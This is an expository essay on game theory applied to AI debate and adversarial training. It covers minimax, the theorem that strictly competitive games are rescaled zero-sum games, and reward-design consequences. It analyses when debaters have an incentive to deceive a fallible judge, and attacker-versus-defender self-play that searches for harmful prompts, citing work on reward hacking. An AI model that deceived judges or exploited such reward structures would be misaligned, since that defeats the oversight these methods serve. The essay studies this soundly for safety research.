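# Does zero-sum modelling of AI debate and adversarial training lose anything?

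## Zero-sum games, AI debate and adversarial training

In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs add to zero at every outcome, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. AI safety researchers use such games to model two ways of training AI systems. In AI debate, two models argue before a human or model judge, and each earns reward for persuading the judge. In adversarial training, an attacker looks for inputs on which a model fails, and the model learns to withstand them. The theory of both methods usually treats the two sides as perfectly opposed. Several safety arguments for debate and adversarial training depend on mathematical properties that zero-sum games have and other two-player games lack, so it matters whether the rewards in actual training runs add to zero.

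### Payoffs, mixed strategies and equilibrium

In a finite two-player game, each player has a finite list of actions and chooses one without seeing the other's choice. In the payoff matrix, each row stands for one of the first player's actions, each column for one of the second player's, and each entry is the first player's payoff. A zero-sum game needs only one matrix, because the second player's payoff is the first player's with the sign reversed. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs add to the same number at every outcome, as r and 1 − r do. Subtracting that number from the second player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's preferences, so what follows holds for both kinds.

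In this example, Alice answers a question and Bob critiques her answer. Alice's answer is either sound or flawed. Bob either checks it or bluffs by raising an objection without checking. A fallible judge then sides with one of them. Each entry below is the probability that the judge sides with Alice. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| | Bob checks | Bob bluffs |
|---|---|---|
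| Alice's answer is sound | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Alice's answer is flawed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Alice earns the entry, r, and Bob earns 1 − r. A real check usually exposes a flaw, but it also tends to confirm a sound answer, in which case Bob loses the debate. A bluff makes a sound answer somewhat less likely to win (Alice's chance drops from 0.8 to 0.6), but it usually misses the flaw in a flawed answer.

No pair of single actions is stable here. If Alice always gives a sound answer, Bob does better to bluff. If Bob always bluffs, Alice does slightly better with a flawed answer. Bob then does better to check, and once he checks, Alice does better to give a sound answer again. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Both players have to randomise to reach one in this game, so each needs a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the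 player's available actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.

Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, solve games of this kind by equalising payoffs. A player who mixes two actions at equilibrium must earn the same from both, since otherwise she would move probability to the better one. So each player's probabilities have to leave the opponent indifferent. Let Alice be sound with probability p. Her chance of winning is

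- 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p if Bob checks,
- 0.6p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.1p if Bob bluffs.

The two are equal when 0.6p = 0.4, which gives p = 2/3. If Bob checks with probability q, Alice wins with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when she is sound and 0.7 − 0.4q when she is flawed. These are equal at q = 1/6, where her chance of winning is 19/30, about 0.633. Bob needs to check only one time in six because a flawed answer, compared with a sound one, raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.1 when he bluffs but lowers it by 0.5 when he checks.

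### The minimax theorem and what follows from it

The security level of a strategy is the lowest expected payoff it can yield, whatever the opponent does. Alice's pure strategies, being sound and being flawed, have security levels of 0.6 and 0.3, so the most she can guarantee herself without randomising is 0.6. Without randomising, the best Bob can do is limit her to 0.7, by bluffing. Mixed strategies close the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. If Alice is sound two thirds of the time, she guarantees herself an expected payoff of 19/30, and if Bob checks one time in six, he limits her to the same payoff.

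John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write A for the payoff matrix and x and y for the players' mixed strategies, so that the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. Then there is a number V, the value of the game, with

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = V = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel suspected before the theorem was proved that some games might have no value even in mixed strategies, and the theorem attracted little notice until von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944.

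Four properties make zero-sum games attractive as a model of training. The first two are that every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff (a unique value), and that her equilibrium strategy is also a security strategy, meaning that it guarantees her as much as any strategy can. Rubinstein (2005), in *Zero Sum Games*, proves both with one short argument. Suppose Alice expects v in an equilibrium. Bob cannot gain by switching strategies, and because his gain is her loss, no switch of his can push Alice below v. Her strategy therefore secures v. Alice cannot gain by switching either, so none of her strategies earns more than v against Bob's, and none can secure more than v. So v is the most Alice can secure. That number depends only on the payoff matrix, so it is the same in every equilibrium. The argument uses exact opposition in one step, from "Bob cannot gain" to "Alice cannot be hurt".

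The third property is interchangeability. If two equilibria exist, Alice's strategy from one and Bob's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium, because her strategy still guarantees her at least V and his still limits her to at most V. An answerer from one training run and a critic from another would therefore also be in equilibrium, provided each run reached one. The fourth property is that no outcome is better for both players than another. Because the total payoff is fixed, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to collude.

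All four can fail once the payoffs stop adding to a constant. The lecture chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* illustrates the contrast with the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other the ballet. Suppose each gets 2 for going together to their own favourite, 1 for going together to the other event, and 0 for an evening apart. Going to football together and going to the ballet together are both equilibria, but their payoffs differ. Choosing football guarantees the football fan only 0, since the partner may be at the ballet, while choosing it with probability 1/3 would guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3. If each follows a different equilibrium, they end up apart, which is worse for both than either evening together.

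Cai, Candogan and colleagues point out in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming finds the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game efficiently, whereas equilibria of general two-player games are hard to compute. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who described these games as one of the few areas in the social sciences to offer "a fairly sharp, unique prediction". If both players use a no-regret algorithm over repeated play, meaning one whose average result catches up with that of the best fixed action in hindsight, their average strategies also converge to an equilibrium.

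### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge without help. Their basic game works as follows.

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may coincide.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.
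5. Each agent learns to maximise its own probability of winning.

The two probabilities add to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and Irving and colleagues treat it as zero-sum. They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the full tree of arguments about holidays, but if both players choose their moves well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

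The proposal rests on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The three researchers hoped that, if this is true, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They also hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would find approximate equilibria, though they knew of no theory explaining why it should converge stably. In support, they offered an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can, given optimal play by the debaters, settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time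 when an honest player and a liar, committed in advance to their labels, took turns revealing them. The players chose their moves by tree search and one of them had to be honest, so the experiment tested whether honesty wins under strong play, not whether training would lead an agent to be honest.

Irving and colleagues considered giving up the zero-sum form because training agents to be convincing sounds close to training them to deceive. One remedy would be to reward both agents when both are honest. They rejected it because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to put into the reward, and because debate depends on each agent having a reason to expose the other, while two agents with a joint reward could tell consistent lies.

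A zero-sum payoff does not by itself make anyone honest. Alice and Bob's game above is a two-step debate with an unreliable judge. At its equilibrium, Alice gives a flawed answer one time in three, and the judge accepts a flawed answer in about 21% of debates. This happens because the judge sides with a flawed answer 70% of the time when Bob bluffs (the bottom right entry in the table). If that figure were below 60%, a sound answer would be Alice's better choice whatever Bob did, and she would never give a flawed one. Honesty at equilibrium therefore depends on the judge's probabilities in the table. The zero-sum form provides a definite equilibrium payoff and a guarantee for each player's strategy.

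Later theory relied heavily on the unique value of zero-sum games. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines a debate as a zero-sum game with utilities u₁ and u₂ = −u₁ and splits it into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. Once the answers are fixed, the argumentation phase is itself a zero-sum game, so it has a unique value. A debater choosing an answer can therefore replace all the later arguments with that value, which reduces the answering phase to an ordinary matrix game. This would not work if different equilibria of the argumentation phase gave a debater different utilities. The paper calls a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to a correct answer. In its simplest model, the debaters reveal features of the world one at a time, and a debate of N rounds is truth-promoting whenever the answer depends on at most N features,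 because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, addressed a different weakness, which was that the 2018 argument could require the honest debater to simulate a computation for an exponential number of steps. Their protocols need only polynomially many, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They also require that when the claim under debate is true, the honest prover wins with probability at least c against every possible opponent, where c is above one half. This guarantee resembles a security level and does not depend on the opponent's reward. They introduce the zero-sum game when they discuss training, and propose that the models learn to win it by self-play.

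### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a single optimisation problem. Let θ be the classifier's parameters, x an image with correct label y, and L the loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly. An attacker may add any perturbation η from a permitted set S, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than a small amount. The trainer's problem is

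min over θ of E[ max over η in S of L(θ, x + η, y) ],

where E is the average over images. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. As a game it is zero-sum by construction, with payoff L for the attacker and −L for the trainer.

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner problem by projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point in S, the attack takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. The classifier then trains on the resulting images. The formula is appealing because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no permitted attack fools the classifier. The worst-case loss is again a security level, but the estimate of it is only as good as the attacker's search, since a weak attack underestimates the inner maximum. Von Neumann's theorem is less useful here than in debate, because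 the loss of a neural network is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the perturbation, and the trainer commits to one θ where the theorem would allow a mixture. The order of play therefore matters, and in the formula the attacker moves last, with full knowledge of the classifier.

With language models the attacker writes prompts and the defender answers them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give the game the same shape. A reward model scores each prompt and response with a number r between −1 and 1, the defender maximises the expected score, and the attacker minimises it:

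min over attackers of (max over defenders of E[r]).

They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. If some prompt drew a response with a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's payoff below the value, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. The attacker would do this because its payoff is the defender's with the sign reversed. An attacker with a different payoff might not send that prompt.

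### Rewards in practice

Rewards in working systems are rarely exactly zero-sum. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice receives the share r of the judge's votes and Bob receives 1 − r, but a player who exceeds a word limit or breaks the output format receives a penalty that is not added to the other's reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the answer, so both debaters can win or both can lose. Liu and colleagues themselves add bonuses outside the zero-sum part of the reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker and a defender never have perfectly opposed objectives.

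Some departures from the zero-sum model are harmless. Paying Bob 1 − r instead of −r, for example, only shifts his payoff by a constant. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that any game between two players with strictly opposed preferences is zero-sum after shifting and rescaling the payoffs. A game with a word-limit penalty or a shared win may not reduce to a zero-sum game in this way. Does the zero-sum model still hold for such games, and if only approximately, how much of each guarantee is left?

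## When two players' payoffs are strictly opposed

If two players' preferences are not strictly opposed, no change of units makes their payoffs add to zero, and the zero-sum model is at best an approximation. The preferences must be strictly opposed over mixed strategies as well as over single outcomes, and textbooks have often blurred these two conditions.

### The definition and the theorem

A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players switch from one pair of mixed strategies to another, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Every pair of mixed strategies in such a game is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other pair makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

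Let A be the matrix of Alice's payoffs and C the matrix of Bob's. Adler and colleagues proved in 2009 that a finite game is strictly competitive exactly when there are a positive number α and a number β such that, at every outcome,

C = β − αA.

When Alice's and Bob's payoffs are strictly opposed, Bob's payoff equals −α times Alice's plus β, where α is positive. The 2009 note writes the game as (A, −B), where A is Alice's payoff matrix and B is the matrix of Bob's losses. It concludes that B = λA + μU, where λ is positive and U is a matrix of ones. Bob's payoff matrix is therefore −B = −λA − μU, so α = λ and β = −μ.

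Showing that the formula implies opposed preferences is easy. If C = β − αA at every outcome, then Bob's expected payoff is β minus α times Alice's for any mixed strategies, because the probabilities add to 1. Whatever raises one expected payoff therefore lowers the other. Deriving the formula from opposed preferences alone is harder.

The theorem is easiest to picture on a graph that shows each outcome as a point, with Alice's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The game is strictly competitive if all the points lie on one downward-sloping straight line (or if they all coincide). In a constant-sum game, the line has slope −1. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) places strictly competitive games between constant-sum games and several wider classes. Games in these wider classes share features with zero-sum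 games, such as equilibria, but their payoffs may not lie on a line.

### A test for strict opposition

The definition covers infinitely many pairs of mixed strategies, but the theorem reduces it to a comparison of finitely many numbers.

1. Find each player's highest and lowest payoff. If one player's payoffs are all equal, the game is strictly competitive only if the other's are all equal too, and the test stops here.
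2. Rescale Alice's payoffs so that her lowest becomes 0 and her highest becomes 1. Her scaled gain at an outcome is (A − lowest A) / (highest A − lowest A).
3. Rescale Bob's payoffs in the opposite direction, so that his highest becomes 0 and his lowest becomes 1. His scaled loss is (highest C − C) / (highest C − lowest C).
4. Compare the two numbers at every outcome. If they agree everywhere, the game is strictly competitive. One disagreement is enough to rule it out.

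If the game passes, α is Bob's range of payoffs divided by Alice's, and β is Bob's highest payoff plus α times Alice's lowest. *General Matching Games* (2025) studies markets in which matched partners then play a game with each other. It uses the same formula to turn strictly competitive games into zero-sum ones, and proves that the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of cells in the matrix.

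In the game from the previous section, r is the probability that the judge sides with Alice. Suppose the trainer changes Bob's payoff from 1 − r to 5 − 10r.

| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Alice's scaled gain | Bob's scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer, Bob checks | 0.8 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound answer, Bob bluffs | 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flawed answer, Bob checks | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
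| Flawed answer, Bob bluffs | 0.7 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns agree, so the game passes. Bob's range is 5 and Alice's is 0.5, which gives α = 10 and β = 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5, as in the trainer's formula. The payoffs add to −2.2 in the first row and 2.3 in the third, so a trainer who only checked whether they add to a constant would wrongly conclude that Alice and Bob had some interest in common.

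The lecture chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* includes a matrix game in which the players' payoffs are not strictly opposed. The row player chooses the top or bottom row, the column player chooses one of three columns, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |

The row player's payoffs run from 1 to 6 and the column player's from 0 to 6. Rescaling gives these figures:

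| Outcome | Row player's scaled gain | Column player's scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Top middle | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Top right | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom middle | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 |

The two columns agree only at the extremes, and the largest gap, about 0.13, is at the top right. The game isn't strictly competitive in the sense of the theorem.

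### Opposed on outcomes, but not on mixtures

The chapter gives this matrix as an example of a strictly competitive game. The chapter's definition compares only pure outcomes, and the players are opposed on those. The row player ranks the six cells from 6 down to 1, and the column player ranks them in reverse order.

The players' payoffs are no longer strictly opposed once they randomise. Suppose the row player mixes the two rows equally while the column player chooses the left column. The expected payoffs are (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 for the row player and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for the column player. The top right cell gives them 5 and 2, so if they move there from the mixture, the row player gains half a point and the column player loses nothing.

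A single entry causes the failure. The payoffs add to 7 in every cell except the bottom left, where they add to 6. If the column player earned 1 there instead of 0, the game would be constant-sum. The column player would still rank the six cells the same way, because 1 would still be the lowest payoff, but the ranking of mixtures would change. The equal mixture of rows against the left column would be worth 2.5 to the column player, more than the 2 at the top right.

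Applying an increasing function to a player's payoffs preserves the order of the outcomes, but only an affine function is sure to preserve the order of all probability mixtures of outcomes. *Stable Matching Games* (2020) uses increasing functions that need not be affine to turn a game into a zero-sum one. Because models in training maximise expected reward, a non-affine transformation can change which strategies are best.

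In the unchanged matrix, no pair of pure strategies is in equilibrium, so the players have to randomise. In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses the top row with probability 5/6, and the column player chooses left with probability 2/5 and middle with probability 3/5. The row player's expected payoff is 3.6. In a zero-sum game, the row player's equilibrium strategy would guarantee that payoff against any opponent. Here it guarantees only 3.5, because a column player who always chooses left holds the row player to (5/6) × 3 + (1/6) × 6 = 3.5. To guarantee 3.6, the row player would have to choose the top row with probability 4/5, which isn't the equilibrium strategy. If the row player made that change, the column player would lose by switching to left. In the original equilibrium, however, the column player is indifferent between left and middle, so nothing rules out a switch to left,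 which would lower the row player's expected payoff by 0.1.

The same thing happens when people bet money. If Alice's winnings are Bob's losses, the two rank all final results in opposite order. But if both dislike risk, both would rather call off a $100 bet on a fair coin, so they agree about that gamble. *The Role of Attitude Toward Risk in Strictly Competitive Decision-Making Situations* studies games that are zero-sum in money between players with exponential utility functions, and identifies which pairs of utility functions preserve the zero-sum condition. The theorem explains which pairs do. Suppose Alice values m dollars at −e^(−am), where a positive a makes her averse to risk, and at least three different sums can change hands. Bob's exponential utility is then a negative affine function of hers only if he likes risk exactly as much as she dislikes it. A reward formula that makes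 the relation between two models' rewards nonlinear, as a logarithm does, has the same effect as such an attitude to risk.

### Why the theorem is harder than the fact about lotteries

A much easier result resembles the theorem, and Adler and colleagues complain that some authors offer it in place of a proof. Suppose Alice and Bob rank all lotteries over a list of outcomes in opposite order, with any probabilities allowed. For any outcome, Alice is indifferent between that outcome and some lottery that gives her best outcome with probability t and her worst with probability 1 − t. Bob must be indifferent too, because his ranking is the reverse of hers. So the outcome lies a fraction t of the way from worst to best for Alice, and the same fraction of the way from best to worst for Bob. If each outcome is plotted by the two players' payoffs, all the outcomes therefore lie on one line.

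Players who randomise independently can't produce every lottery over outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob want a half chance of "sound answer, Bob checks" and a half chance of "flawed answer, Bob bluffs". They would both need to act on the same coin toss. If each tosses their own coin, all four outcomes occur with probability 1/4. Independent players can produce only product distributions, in which the probability of each outcome is the probability of Alice's action times the probability of Bob's. If each player has ten actions, an arbitrary lottery over the hundred outcomes has 99 free probabilities, while two independent players have nine each, 18 in total.

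Strict competitiveness therefore assumes opposed preferences over a much smaller set of gambles. The easy argument happens to work in Alice and Bob's game because Alice's best and worst outcomes are in the same column. Bob can always check while Alice randomises between those two outcomes, so no other outcome gets any probability. When the best and worst outcomes are in different rows and different columns, the players can't mix them independently without also putting some probability on two other cells, about which nothing is yet known.

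### The combinatorial proof

The first proof by Adler and colleagues avoids this obstacle by using the cell where the players' scaled payoffs differ most. The proof assumes that the game is strictly competitive and that neither player's payoffs are all equal.

1. *The extreme outcomes coincide.* Where Alice's payoff is highest, Bob's must be lowest. If it weren't, some other outcome would be worse for Bob, and strict competitiveness would make that outcome better for Alice, who already has her maximum. By the same reasoning, Bob's payoff is highest exactly where Alice's is lowest.
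2. *Rescale.* Compute Alice's scaled gain and Bob's scaled loss as in the test. Both equal 1 at Alice's best outcome and 0 at her worst. Rescaling leaves every preference as it was.
3. *Find the largest discrepancy.* Let D be Bob's scaled loss minus Alice's scaled gain in each cell. Suppose D isn't zero everywhere, and let s be a cell where its absolute value is largest, with D = d. Since D is zero at all the extreme outcomes, Alice's scaled gain at s lies strictly between 0 and 1.
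4. *Mix the best and worst outcomes.* If these share a row or column, one player randomises, with probability p on the action that leads to Alice's best outcome. Otherwise both players put probability p on their part of the best outcome and 1 − p on their part of the worst. As p rises from 0 to 1, Alice's expected scaled gain moves continuously from 0 to 1. At some p strictly between 0 and 1, it equals her scaled gain at s.
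5. *Derive the contradiction.* At that p, Alice is indifferent between the mixture and s, so Bob must be indifferent as well. The expected value of D under the mixture is therefore d. But that expected value is an average of entries no larger than d in absolute value, and it gives positive weight to Alice's best outcome, where D is zero. Such an average has to be smaller than d in absolute value.

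So D is zero everywhere, and undoing the rescaling gives C = β − αA. When both players randomise in step 4, the only fact the proof needs about the two extra cells is that their discrepancies don't exceed the largest one.

*General Matching Games* proves that any payoff between a matrix's lowest and highest entries can arise with one of the players using a pure strategy. But both players may still need to randomise here. If only one does, the two cells that player mixes may not be extreme ones, so D may not be zero in either, and step 5 would fail.

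The argument also gives a concrete violation for any game that fails the test after passing step 1. In the lecture chapter's matrix, the largest discrepancy is at the top right, where the row player's scaled gain is 0.8. The row player's best and worst outcomes are both in the bottom row, so suppose the row player chooses bottom and the column player chooses left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The row player expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, the same as at the top right. The column player expects 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, compared with 2 at the top right, and so prefers the top right, while the row player is indifferent.

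### The algebraic proof

The second proof treats the comparison between two pairs of strategies as a polynomial. The polynomial P = xᵀAy − x′ᵀAy′ is the difference in Alice's expected payoff between the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′), and Q is the same expression with Bob's losses B in place of A. Strict competitiveness means that P and Q always have the same sign.

Wherever P + Q is zero, P and Q must both be zero, since otherwise they would have opposite signs. Every root of P + Q is therefore also a root of P. Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, which relates the roots of polynomials to divisibility, then implies that P is a multiple of P + Q, given a technical condition that Adler and colleagues say is easy to verify. P can't be factored, because any factorisation would create terms that combine primed with unprimed variables. The multiple must therefore be constant, so Q is a constant multiple of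 P, and the constant is positive because their signs agree. Adding the same number to every cell of a matrix doesn't change these differences, so the result also allows a constant β.

### From folk theorem to general theorem

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) traces the claim to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, which relied on it to justify treating strictly competitive games as zero-sum. Thirty years later, Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in a survey of game theory. He noted that opposed preferences must extend to mixed outcomes, and inferred from this that suitable utility functions make the payoffs sum to zero. He gave no proof and didn't define which utility functions were suitable.

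Meanwhile, the term "strictly competitive" had acquired two meanings. Raiffa's 1953 definition compared pure strategies only, and other authors treated the class as including more than the zero-sum games. Adler and colleagues dismiss the pure-strategy version as a generalisation "of no interest". It matters for reward design, though, because a designer who checks only that Bob does worse whenever Alice does better has checked the weaker condition. Khan and colleagues warn that players whose interests are opposed over pure outcomes generally no longer have opposed interests once they can randomise.

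The 2009 proofs cover games with finitely many actions. In 2023 Roberto Raimondo used functional analysis to extend the result to games where each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and the payoffs vary continuously. Khan and colleagues then proved a version that covers both kinds of game. It requires only that each player's set of strategies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two strategies in it, and that each payoff is linear in each player's strategy separately.

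The main proof in Adler and colleagues' note is short because it uses a result that Peter Fishburn and Fred Roberts had published three decades earlier, in 1978. Fishburn and Roberts showed that if two payoff functions represent the same ranking of pairs of strategies, and both are linear in each strategy, then one is a positive affine rescaling of the other. In a strictly competitive game, Bob's payoff and the negative of Alice's represent the same ranking, so they differ only by such a rescaling. The 1978 result is the counterpart for independent players of the easy fact about lotteries.

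Khan and colleagues also derive the general theorem from the finite one. Two pairs of strategies that give Alice different payoffs determine α and β. For any third pair, the finite theorem applies to the small game in which each player has only the strategies that appear in these three pairs, so the third pair's payoffs lie on the line through the payoffs of the first two. Since the third pair was arbitrary, every pair's payoffs lie on that line.

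The general version is the relevant one for language models, because they can produce too many texts to list in a matrix. In the theorem, a model's strategy is a probability distribution over texts or, in a longer exchange, over complete plans of play. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities but not in the network's weights, and averaging two models' weights doesn't average their behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to weights.

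The test doesn't require listing every possible text. If the training code computes Bob's reward as 5 − 10r, where r is Alice's reward, every possible debate lies on the line. If the code contains other terms, two outcomes with different expected rewards for Alice determine the only line the others could lie on, and a third outcome off that line proves that the game isn't strictly competitive. When rewards are estimated from a limited number of debates, sampling noise will push some points off the line even if the game is strictly competitive, so a small departure doesn't prove a shared interest.

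## What rescaling changes and what it leaves alone

When a trainer rewards Bob with 5 − 10r instead of 1 − r, every number in his payoff matrix changes, but neither player has a reason to play differently. The same is true of any positive affine rescaling, which multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive constant and adds a constant. Scale does matter when a player adds up payoffs from several games, or when one model learns from both players' rewards.

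### One game with separate players

If Bob's payoffs C become αC + β, with α positive, his expected payoff from any pair of mixed strategies is multiplied by α and then increased by β. His best replies to Alice therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, since an equilibrium is a pair of best replies. The security level of each of his strategies changes by the same formula, so the same strategy still has the highest security level.

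In the running example, if Alice gives a sound answer with probability p and Bob is paid 5 − 10r, he expects 2 − 5p from checking and p − 2 from bluffing. These are equal at p = 2/3, as before. Bob still checks one time in six, because that probability depends only on Alice's payoffs. His equilibrium payoff changes from 11/30 to −4/3, which is the same result in different units. Any tolerance must be converted too. If Bob could gain at most 0.01 by switching strategies when paid 1 − r, he could gain up to 0.1 when paid 5 − 10r, although his strategy is no worse.

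Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved a converse. Among transformations that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff alone, only positive affine ones preserve the equilibria of every game. Because the functions may differ from outcome to outcome, the added constant may depend on what the opponent does, which makes Tewolde's class slightly wider than the rescalings above.

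That extra freedom preserves equilibria but can change the payoff a strategy guarantees. Suppose the trainer gives Alice a bonus of 0.5 whenever Bob bluffs. She can't affect whether he bluffs, so her best replies don't change, and at equilibrium she still gives a sound answer two thirds of the time. But that strategy now guarantees her only 0.633, while always giving a sound answer would guarantee 0.8. The players also have a common interest, because if Alice's answer is sound and Bob switches from checking to bluffing, both earn more. Game theorists call such a game strategically zero-sum because it has the same best replies as a zero-sum game, even though the players' payoffs may not be opposed.

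### The objection to the term "zero-sum"

Demski argues in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* that adding two players' utilities requires an assumption about how to compare them. In the post's example, matching pennies, Alice and Bob each call heads or tails. Alice gets 1 if the calls match and Bob gets 1 if they differ, so the payoffs add to 1. Subtracting a half from every payoff makes them add to zero. So does subtracting 1 from Alice's payoffs alone, although the game then looks unfair because she can only lose and Bob can only gain. Multiplying Alice's original payoffs by 100 makes the total 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob does. All four versions are the same game, and in each the outcomes lie on a line of negative slope when one player's payoffs are plotted against the other's.

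Demski suggests the term "completely adversarial" for games in which no outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. He argues that if players can use mixed strategies, only games whose payoffs all lie on a downward-sloping line qualify. His argument assumes that mixing makes the set of achievable payoffs convex, but the affine theorem gives the same conclusion without that assumption.

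The everyday meaning of "zero-sum" causes a separate confusion. People call theft or an election zero-sum because it transfers a fixed amount of something. One commenter on the post warned that calling politics zero-sum encourages people to use minimax reasoning where it doesn't apply, and preferred "zero-sum in political power". Similarly, a debate can be zero-sum in the judge's votes without being zero-sum in the rewards.

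Demski's objection applies fully to two models with separate weights, because neither model's training combines its reward with the other's. If a training procedure does add the rewards, their relative size is meaningful.

### Networks of players

Cai and Daskalakis, in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, study networks in which each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour. Each player must use the same mixed strategy in all these games and earns the sum of the payoffs. If every pair's game is zero-sum, much of the two-player theory still holds. The equilibria form a convex set, linear programming finds one efficiently, and the players' average strategies under no-regret learning converge to equilibrium. The same results hold if every pair's game is constant-sum, even if the constant differs from pair to pair.

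Other guarantees fail even in these networks. Cai and colleagues give an example with three players, here called Alice, Bob and Carol. Bob plays matching pennies with each of the others. He beats Alice if their pennies differ and beats Carol if they match. Alice can only show heads. If Carol also shows heads, Bob wins one game and loses the other whatever he does. There is one equilibrium where he shows tails, which gives Carol 1, and another where he tosses a coin, which gives her 0 on average. So Carol's equilibrium payoff isn't unique. Her security strategy is to toss a coin, but she doesn't do that in any equilibrium.

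Cai and Daskalakis prove that networks of strictly competitive games don't behave like networks of zero-sum games, even though each strictly competitive game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Finding an equilibrium in a network of strictly competitive games is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game. The arithmetic behind this is short. It starts with any matrix A and two players who play two games at once, using the same strategies in both.

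| | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2A | −A |
| Game 2 | −A | 2A |
| Total | A | A |

Each game is strictly competitive on its own, but when the games are added together, the players have identical interests. The construction extends to any two-player game, because a game with payoffs C and D is the sum of a common-interest game, which pays both players (C + D)/2, and a zero-sum game, which pays them (C − D)/2 and −(C − D)/2. Three strictly competitive games are therefore enough. The theorem allows only one game per pair of players, so Cai and Daskalakis give each player a twin and add a third player whose zero-sum games with the twins force them to use the same probabilities at equilibrium.

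Rescaling fails only when the games require inconsistent scales. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) defines a "rescaled zero-sum" network as one where a single positive coefficient for each player makes the weighted payoffs add to zero. Multiplying each player's payoffs by that coefficient produces a zero-sum network with the same best replies. The scales work like exchange rates. If one unit of Bob's payoff trades for three of Alice's, and one of Carol's for two of Bob's, then one of Carol's must trade for six of Alice's. The rates can conflict only if the games form a closed loop, and two games between the same pair already form one. A trainer can therefore always find consistent units when one answerer plays a single strictly competitive game with each of several critics and the critics don't play one another.

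### One model in both roles

Debate systems often train a single model to play both sides. Kenton and colleagues train the model as Alice on roughly half of each batch and as Bob on the other half. Both halves update the same weights, while the judge stays fixed. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also trains one model to play both sides, in tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and uses the prompt to tell the model which side it is on.

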